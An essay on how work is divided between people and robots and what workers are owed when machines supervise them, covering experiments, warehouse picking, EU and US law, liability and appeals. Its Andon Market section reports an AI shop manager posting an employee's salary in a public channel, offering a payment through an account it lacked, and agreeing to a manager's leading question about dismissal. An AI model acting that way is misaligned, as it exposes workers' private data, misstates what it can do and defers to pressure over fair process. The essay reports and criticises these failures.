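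Five minutes is a long time to plan a job that takes less than ten. The planning time would matter much less if a team could use the same plan all day, though a plan for a whole day would also take longer to make. Participants planned with pen and paper and made only one plan of each kind, so practice would probably have helped them.

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it divided all the work, and least willing if they had to divide it all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like partial control best. The published tests show that this pattern is unlikely to be chance, but not how strong the preference was. Participants' comments were more varied. One found planning for three agents "a headache", while another wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but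 let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

No participant in the experiment had full control of the team, because the robot put the tasks in order under all three arrangements and its scheduling software signaled when people should start each one. Participants who preferred robot control were therefore giving up only part of the planning, and they may have felt they had little control to lose.

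A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, whom the researchers slowed to the robot's pace. The co-leader pretended to write schedules by hand while the same software produced them. Who divided the work now made much less difference to people's answers, clearly affecting only their satisfaction with the team's performance and whether they thought the team had been as fast as possible. The preference for giving up control therefore seems to have been largely specific to the robot. A likely reason is that the PR2 took two minutes to fetch a kit, longer than most people take, so planning was the only thing it did better than its teammates.

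When participants chose only their own tasks, those working with the robot took on about 12% more work than the software would have given them, while those working with a human took on about 11% less. Gombolay and colleagues connect the extra work to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take them and overestimate how long it will take others. They suggest that this bias may be stronger with a robot teammate. If so, people who choose their own tasks when working with a robot might overload themselves.

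### When people preferred to decide

Tausch (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction*, based on two experiments, one online and one in a laboratory. In the online experiment, 151 people, just over half of them students, imagined making lollipops alongside a robot. The work had eight steps, from collecting the sticks to wrapping the sweets. One group read that management had divided the steps, and another read that the robot had. Both groups received the same division, with four steps for the person and four for the robot. The third group divided the steps themselves, except for one that the robot couldn't do.

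People who divided the work themselves gave higher average ratings than the other groups on every measure. The table shows the differences in points.

| Rating | Compared with the robot deciding | Compared with management deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| Satisfaction with how the decision was made | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| Satisfaction with the division itself | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Satisfaction with the day's output | 0.60 | 0.82 |

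Who decided how to divide the work accounted for 18% of the variation in people's satisfaction with the process, which is a large effect by the usual standards in psychology. The last row is the most surprising, because dividing the work themselves made people happier with the day's output even though everyone read that it was 10,000 lollipops.

Those who chose gave themselves about three and a half steps on average instead of four. Having less work doesn't seem to explain their satisfaction, though, because which tasks they chose made no measurable difference to it. The 50 people in this group divided the work in 37 different ways, so management could hardly have found one plan that suited them all. Six kept only the step that the robot couldn't do, and one took all eight.

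Participants rated the robot's decision much like management's, and about 40% of those in the robot group later misremembered the story, saying the company had divided the work. In a real workplace they would have been partly right, because a robot's authority to assign work comes from the firm.

*Human–robot interaction* (Tausch, Peifer and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 87 people made goods with a robot. A support system divided the tasks for some participants, others could revise the system's proposal, and the rest decided for themselves. Those who decided for themselves felt the most autonomy and control over the process, but also put in the most mental effort. People with no influence tended to be less satisfied with the process. Participants preferred to divide the work themselves and to be able to adapt the division. Where a system was involved, their satisfaction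 depended on how much they trusted it. Tausch describes the effects across the two experiments as medium to large.

### Why the results conflict

Participants in the online study only imagined making lollipops, so they never had to live with a bad plan. This may have exaggerated the benefits of deciding, but it can't have created all of them, because the 87 people in the laboratory did real work with a robot and also felt more autonomy when they decided.

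The time and effort that planning takes is a better explanation. The lollipop story had no deadline or target, and the output was the same whoever decided. The Lego participants had instructions to be quick, and they had to schedule 16 tasks among three agents within a set of time limits. The researchers didn't tell them how long they had taken, but five minutes of planning is long enough to notice. When Gombolay and colleagues first presented the robot experiment in 2014, they concluded that workers would rather be part of an efficient team than have a role in scheduling, if keeping the role makes the team less efficient. That gives no reason to think people would give up the role if keeping it had no downside.

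Some of the burden came from planning for other people. The Lego participants had to consider a human assistant as well as a robot, while the lollipop makers planned only for themselves and a machine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Lego participants who chose only their own tasks spent less than two minutes choosing and still preferred to leave everything to the robot.

The researchers also asked different questions. Gombolay and colleagues asked about the robot, the team and whether people would work with the robot again, but not about how much freedom people felt they had. Tausch asked about freedom and about satisfaction with the decision. Someone could say, without contradicting herself, that she felt freer when she did the planning but would rather the robot did it.

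The findings on satisfaction with results still conflict. Lego participants were happier with the team's performance when the robot had divided the work, but lollipop makers were happier with the output when they had divided it themselves. I think the effort of planning probably explains this too. Researchers could check by repeating the Lego experiment with software that instantly shows how long each plan would take. If people still let the robot divide the work, the effort of planning would not be what put them off doing it themselves.

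None of this shows what a factory worker would want after a year of working with a robot. Gombolay and colleagues point out that their participants were students and young professionals who worked with the robot for 90 minutes and had no reason to fear that it would replace them. A worker who fears being replaced may value a say in the schedule for reasons that did not arise in the Lego task.

### Who leads in the aisle

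In order picking, the robot can lead and the picker follow, or the other way round. Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster (2023) compared the two in an experiment where people did real picking work. Introducing the robot raised job satisfaction under both arrangements, but more when people followed the robot. Following it also improved their self-esteem.

People seem to get more done when they lead the robot. Rotterdam School of Management reports that in its experiments, pickers who led the robot were in many cases more productive than those who followed it, although this depended on the picker's personality. MHL News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024) reports that pickers who led were 8.3% more productive than those who followed in an experiment described in the Harvard Business Review.

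So pickers may be happier when they get less done, which doesn't fit the idea that people simply prefer whatever is fastest. However, the picking research measured productivity and job satisfaction in separate studies, according to the doctoral thesis behind it, *Leader-follower relationships in technologically advanced operations* (2023). Perhaps following a robot is restful because pickers don't have to find their way, and a difference of 8% is hard to notice while working. This explanation fits the mental effort that Tausch and colleagues measured in people who made their own decisions.

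Leading a robot down an aisle also gives a picker much less control than dividing the work would. She may set the pace and perhaps the route, but the firm's software still assigns her orders. The 8.3% gain is a reason to let her lead the robot, but it provides little evidence about whether she could plan a shift better than the software.

Working warehouses have tried robots that follow people. One pilot test of a truck that automatically follows the picker drew on more than two million visits to storage locations. Field data on this kind of picking show that a robot can cut the time for a task by up to a third, with the most benefit on short-distance orders. But the savings were measured against work without a robot, so they don't show whether the person or the robot should lead.

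### Letting staff choose from workable plans

Firms have options between letting a robot assign every task and having a worker assign them all by hand. *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), from EAPRIL, a European association for research on learning, contrasts static allocation with adaptive task sharing. In static allocation, someone decides who does each task when designing the process, while adaptive task sharing lets workers move tasks between themselves and the robot as they work.

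People can divide the work well only if they know how much time a change will add. Suppose Kate is tired of labels and claims one of Mia's jobs before the robot plans the rest. The team can still finish in 40 minutes if she claims the scanner, but needs at least 50 if she claims the display. She couldn't easily have guessed that claiming the display would add twice as much time as claiming the scanner.

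The software could instead work out several complete plans and let the staff choose one.

| Plan | Mia | Kate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scanner, display | Both batches of labels | 30 |
| B | One batch of labels, display | Scanner, one batch of labels | 40 |
| C | Scanner, one batch of labels | One batch of labels, display | 50 |

If a lorry has to leave in 45 minutes, the software drops plan C. Kate can also see from the list that giving her all the labels saves ten minutes, so she doesn't have to ask "why me?" *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* describes the balance such a design has to strike: workers shouldn't face decisions that are too complex for them, but leaving them out of scheduling altogether demands too little of them. Choosing from three finished plans is a much smaller task than searching through 1.7 million ways to divide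 the work.

The closest arrangement in these experiments was in the laboratory, where people could revise a proposal. Some of the Lego participants asked for the same thing. Letting staff revise the proposal can even save time when they know something the software doesn't, such as that Kate has hurt her wrist and will label slowly today. Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which veteran operators using rules of thumb sometimes produced better plans than optimisation algorithms.

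When the Lego participants chose their own tasks, the whole job took about two minutes (22%) longer than under robot control. Part of the delay was time spent deciding, and part arose because the robot had to fit everyone else's work around their choices. Offering complete plans should reduce the second delay, but people still have to stop and read them, which is reasonable at the start of a shift but wastes time if they do it before every pick.

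Having a person choose from a list of plans also becomes less practical as more people depend on the plan. In a warehouse with forty pickers in narrow aisles, the list may be out of date by the time anyone has read it. The robot should probably handle the moment-to-moment routing there, and staff should make larger decisions in advance, such as who works in which zone.

A list of plans can also give people less choice than it appears to. When time is short, only one plan may be workable, and it would be more honest to present it as an assignment. A firm could pad the list with bad plans so that staff always pick the one it wants. Staff could guard against this by asking to see a plan the software left out, along with its finishing time.

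Someone also has to decide who chooses the plan. In the lollipop experiment, each person's choice affected only themselves and an imaginary robot, but if Mia chooses from the list, she also assigns Kate's work. As Kate's teammate, she has no authority to do that, and if she picked plan A every day, Kate would label as many returns as she did under the fastest schedule. They could take turns instead. On Kate's days they might use plan C, and Mia would finish 20 minutes before Kate, but Kate would finally get some practice building displays.

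## What workers are owed when a machine supervises them

Supervisors owe the people they direct a way to complain, along with several other things, and a firm that gives a supervisor's work to a machine still owes workers all of these. Kate can complain to Mia over lunch if Mia chooses plan A again, but if software chooses it, Kate can complain only if the firm has given her someone to complain to.

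### Duties that come with directing people

A machine that directs an employee with a firm's authority has to keep its orders within the job and hours she agreed to. It can easily overstep the hours because it runs around the clock. Even a message that requires no action that night is a nuisance, because she has to open it to find out whether it can wait until morning. The firm can prevent this by holding all non-emergency messages until her next shift.

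By Raz's test, a picker's tasks should be safe, since she has strong reasons not to get hurt. They should also be possible, both individually and together. Suppose a system tells her to cover the till until noon and to finish sixty returns in the stockroom by noon. She could do either but not both, so whichever she drops, the record will show that she failed.

Workers plan around rules, so a supervisor should apply them the same way to everyone and from one month to the next. If nobody has enforced a rule for months, staff will reasonably think it has lapsed. A supervisor who wants to enforce it again should announce when enforcement will resume instead of punishing the next person who breaks it.

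Supervisors learn about people's pay, illnesses and family troubles because the job requires it, and they should use what they learn only for the job. U.S. federal law gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss their own pay, but the employee decides whether to do so.

A supervisor should listen to a worker before deciding whether to discipline her, while what she says can still change the decision. Records leave things out. A clock-in time shows that a worker was late, but not that she had to wait for a colleague who had the keys.

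Finally, someone at the firm has to be able to explain an order, reverse it and apologise for it, because a machine can't take responsibility. The Conversation describes how a man named Diallo lost his job after a previous manager failed to renew his contract on a new computer system. Automated systems that didn't use AI then carried out the dismissal, and Diallo's managers could neither explain it nor overrule it.

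Many human managers neglect these duties, and a machine that met them more often would be an improvement. But a bad setting can affect every site that runs the software, not just the one team a bad manager usually affects.

### The shop that Luna manages

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, is the best-documented case of an AI system managing employees. Its manager, Luna, is software built on Anthropic's Claude models, not a robot. It messages staff on Slack, a workplace chat service, and can check the shop's security cameras. The shop is a single case with about three employees, and its owner benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup behind it.

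That startup, Andon Labs, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off. The shop opened on 1 April 2026. Luna gave the staff their daily instructions, but Andon Labs formally employs them, guarantees their pay and can step in when an automatic check finds Luna breaking its own instructions.

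Luna was very lenient. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes 27 late arrivals to which Luna replied with some version of "no worries". Luna also approved every request for time off, including late ones that forced the shop to close for lack of staff. When a worker asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through Venmo, a payment app where it had no account.

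Luna was obliging, but it neglected other duties. It regularly messaged staff late at night and at weekends, and it posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. Neither seems to have involved ill will, so employers who judge a machine supervisor by its tone could miss such failures. A firm could have prevented both with simple software limits, such as a delay on night messages and no access to pay data when writing to a shared channel.

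The lateness had more serious consequences. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that Luna wrote an employee handbook after being asked whether the shop had basic rules. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, and Andon Labs says information sometimes drops out of the text Luna is using.

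One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. On another day the employee told Luna to expect them at 10:45. Luna answered that this was "no problem at all", but the employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna excused each late arrival and gave no warnings.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, noting that there was "no prior formal step on file". An Andon Labs manager then told Luna that staff had already held several formal conversations with the employee offline, and asked it to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this person. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted this was a leading question, according to Profil's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian account of Perrigo's report for TIME. Luna then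 recommended dismissal and, according to Pirate Wires (2026), advised that a person should break the news in conversation. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Petersson defends the outcome by saying that a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. That is probably true, and few shops could tolerate such lateness for long. But that boss would also have made it clear sooner that lateness mattered. The handbook counted only unexcused late arrivals, and Luna had excused these as they happened. The employee could fairly have said that they had hardly broken the shop's rules, except perhaps on days like the one when they arrived even later than promised.

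Whether the employee had a proper hearing depends on what was said offline. If someone at Andon Labs told them plainly that their job was at risk and listened to the reply, the dismissal was much fairer than Luna's messages suggest. Luna had to take the manager's word for this. The employee did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven leading AI models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the leading question, they tested how readily the models agree with a manager as well as their judgement. An employer could easily use such a question to get a machine to recommend a dismissal, then present the recommendation as independent support.

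When the same employee wrote that they were popping out during a shift, Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave" and told them not to go even for a few minutes, whatever the reason. Luna had reason to worry, since the camera soon showed the shop open and empty, but it gave the order before asking why the employee was going. California generally entitles people who work more than five hours to a meal break free of duties, and anyone may need to leave in an emergency. A supervisor who schedules one person at a time has to arrange cover for these absences. Luna instead recorded the incident as further support for a dismissal that people had already approved.

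The dismissal didn't lead to consistent rules. In July, another employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on a newer model, logged this as "no issue".

Luna's staff disagree about what it is like to have an AI boss. Kaia Rivera, who unlocks the shop in the mornings, told the New York Times that Luna was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had, but added, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." She doubted that an AI boss could work without humans. A part-time worker told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was not troubled that a colleague he found unreliable was dismissed, and worried more about the shop losing money. Felix Carson agreed that a human boss would have acted sooner, but told TIME that he found working under an AI repugnant and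 did it because he needed a job.

Carson's objection would remain even if Luna had a perfect memory. The rest of the evidence concerns faults that engineers may be able to fix. Luna was still managing the shop, on a newer version of Claude, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covered it on 2 December. But Petersson told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

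### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes workplace systems as high-risk if they are meant to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The wording on task allocation probably doesn't cover a robot that sends a picker to aisle 12 because she is nearest, since her location is hardly a personal trait. It would probably cover the robot if it chose her for being the fastest picker this month. A routing system that also scores pickers' speed for their managers would be high-risk because of the scoring.

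Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. Workers can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A dismissal would qualify, but the choice of Mia over a coworker to unload a truck usually would not.

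These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, backed a new date of 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. An employer in the EU therefore may not use a warehouse robot to infer from a picker's face whether she resents an order.

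The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects. People generally have a right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. Routine instructions are too minor to count. A firm can't necessarily avoid the rule by having someone sign off on the machine's decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. At Andon Market, some of the influence ran from a person to the software, which a rule about automated decisions is poorly suited to cover.

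The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Where a state has missed that deadline, workers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The directive covers automated systems that affect how platforms organise assignments, so an ordinary instruction to collect a meal may well come under its rules on information and explanation. A human must take any decision to suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can also ask for a review of certain decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The directive doesn't cover a warehouse employee whose firm isn't a labour platform, even if a robot directs her all day.

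American states have taken narrower and more varied approaches.

| Law | What it requires | Is "go to aisle 12" covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which employers already using such systems must follow by 1 January 2027 | Notice and access to information about significant decisions, including the allocation of work, that technology makes without human involvement | Quite possibly, if the system uses personal information and the employer is large enough. Workers often can't opt out of work allocation. |
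| California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022 | Written notice of quotas, and no quota that prevents breaks, toilet visits or compliance with safety law | Not by itself. A required number of picks per hour is covered if missing it can lead to punishment. |
| Illinois's amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026 | Notice when employers use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and conditions of employment, and a ban on uses that discriminate | Usually not. A pattern of giving one group the worst work could be. |

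In 2025, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought its notice requirements would apply to harmless tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version in 2026. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but legislators delayed its start, and it covered decisions about access to jobs rather than daily instructions.

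Most of these laws sensibly concentrate on dismissal, pay and discrimination, but a robot supervises mainly through small instructions, whose effects on a worker's back or her chances of learning a new job build up over months. The California quota law suits warehouses best because it regulates the pace of work, whether a person or a machine sets it.

### Who answers for a harmful order

Suppose a robot tells Sam to drive a forklift through aisle 12. Dana reported a broken bolt in the racking that morning, but nobody closed the aisle in the software. Sam notices that the racking is leaning, drives in anyway and brushes against it. A pallet falls and breaks Kate's foot.

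The robot's maker is responsible if its product was defective, for example if the software ignored aisle closures. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability counts software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. American software makers may also face claims, not just their customers. *From Hire to Fire* describes a case in which a man over forty applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems run by Workday, a personnel software company, and received only rejections. A court allowed his discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action. In Sam's case the software worked as designed but had out-of-date information, so the maker's responsibility seems small, unless closing an aisle was so awkward that staff predictably put it off.

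The employer bears the most responsibility, because the robot's order was the employer's own, and it controlled the building and had received Dana's report. The employer can't treat the robot as a careless employee whose mistake was beyond its control, because it decided what information the robot would have and what orders the robot could give. In the United States, workers' compensation would usually pay for Kate's treatment without requiring her to prove fault, but it would also usually prevent her from suing her employer.

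Dana's responsibility depends on what she could have done. If she could have closed the aisle with one click and forgot, she shares the blame. If only the maker's support desk could close it, she did her part by reporting the bolt. De Stefano (2025) argues that AI at work both augments and disempowers managers as well as workers. Dana, for example, may be able to watch forty pickers at once but be unable to change any of their routes.

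Like Owens's soldier, Sam is still responsible for what the order didn't specify. The robot didn't tell him to brush against the racking, and he saw that the racking was leaning. He is less to blame if he was new and couldn't recognise the danger, or if the firm had penalised him the last time he refused.

Blaming one of these people doesn't reduce the blame on the others, so Sam's carelessness doesn't make the firm any less responsible for failing to close the aisle. But investigators may look only at what Sam did, because the log shows that he accepted the task at 14:02, while Dana's report is in an email folder and the decision about who can close aisles is in a contract.

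In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even when that person had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was far from blameless. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

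People can also put too much blame on the machine. Fortune (2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group study in which nearly a third of managers described AI as a teammate or employee, and human staff were more likely to blame such AI "employees" for mistakes. Headlines about Andon Market such as "AI fires employee" have a similar effect, because they put Luna at the centre of a decision that people prompted, reviewed and carried out.

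To prevent both mistakes, a firm should record more than the worker's last click. For each order, it should also record which rule produced it, what information the system had, who approved the rule and who could have stopped the order. The firm should name the person responsible for each of these in advance, because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

### Refusing an order and appealing

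Sam would have been safest if he could have refused, and the law gives him some protection. EU safety law forbids employers from penalising workers who leave an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. American federal rules protect a refusal when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, has no time to get an inspection and has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the problem. A worker who objects only that a load is too heavy, or that the job isn't hers, depends much more on the firm's own procedure.

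A workable procedure begins with an "I can't do this" option beside "done" on the robot's screen. Sam would choose a reason, such as danger, a task outside his job or a lack of training. If the reason is danger, the robot should stop giving that order to anyone. Otherwise it may send the next driver into aisle 12. A shift lead who can close the aisle should then come and look within a few minutes.

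If nobody is at risk, the firm can reasonably ask the worker to do the task first and complain afterwards, as human managers often do. A named person with the power to change the assignment should reply to her by a fixed date. The Platform Work Directive's two-week limit for replies is reasonable for a complaint about how the system shares out work, but far too long for one about tomorrow's shift.

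Some workers will refuse orders just because they dislike them, as firms may fear. If each of forty pickers refused two orders a shift and a shift lead spent three minutes on each refusal, the refusals would take up four hours of the lead's time. That is a lot of time, but much of it would probably be spent on bad orders that the firm needed to know about. If someone misuses refusals, the shift lead can talk to them, as with any other problem at work.

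The system shouldn't count a refusal against a worker while someone is still reviewing it, or afterwards if she refused in good faith. The firm also has to tell staff this, or they won't press the button. Temporary staff need the same protection, and may need it more, since a firm can punish them by not asking them back.

Disciplinary decisions should follow a stricter procedure. The person who decides should not be the one who asked the machine for its recommendation, and should see the whole exchange, including any leading questions. The worker should be able to see the evidence and reply before any decision. Under this procedure, the person deciding at Andon Market would have read Luna's cheerful responses to the late arrivals alongside the attendance record, and could have asked the employee what they thought those responses meant.

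Appeals can also improve the rules for everyone. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that evaluated people's edits to Wikipedia and sometimes overruled them. The editors couldn't alter the program themselves, but they took their objections to its developers, who refined its rules, limited its authority and set up formal ways to challenge its judgements. Wikipedia's volunteers could argue in public and leave whenever they liked, which few warehouse workers can afford to do. A firm could give its staff some of the same influence by publishing how many orders people refused each month, why, and what it changed as a result.
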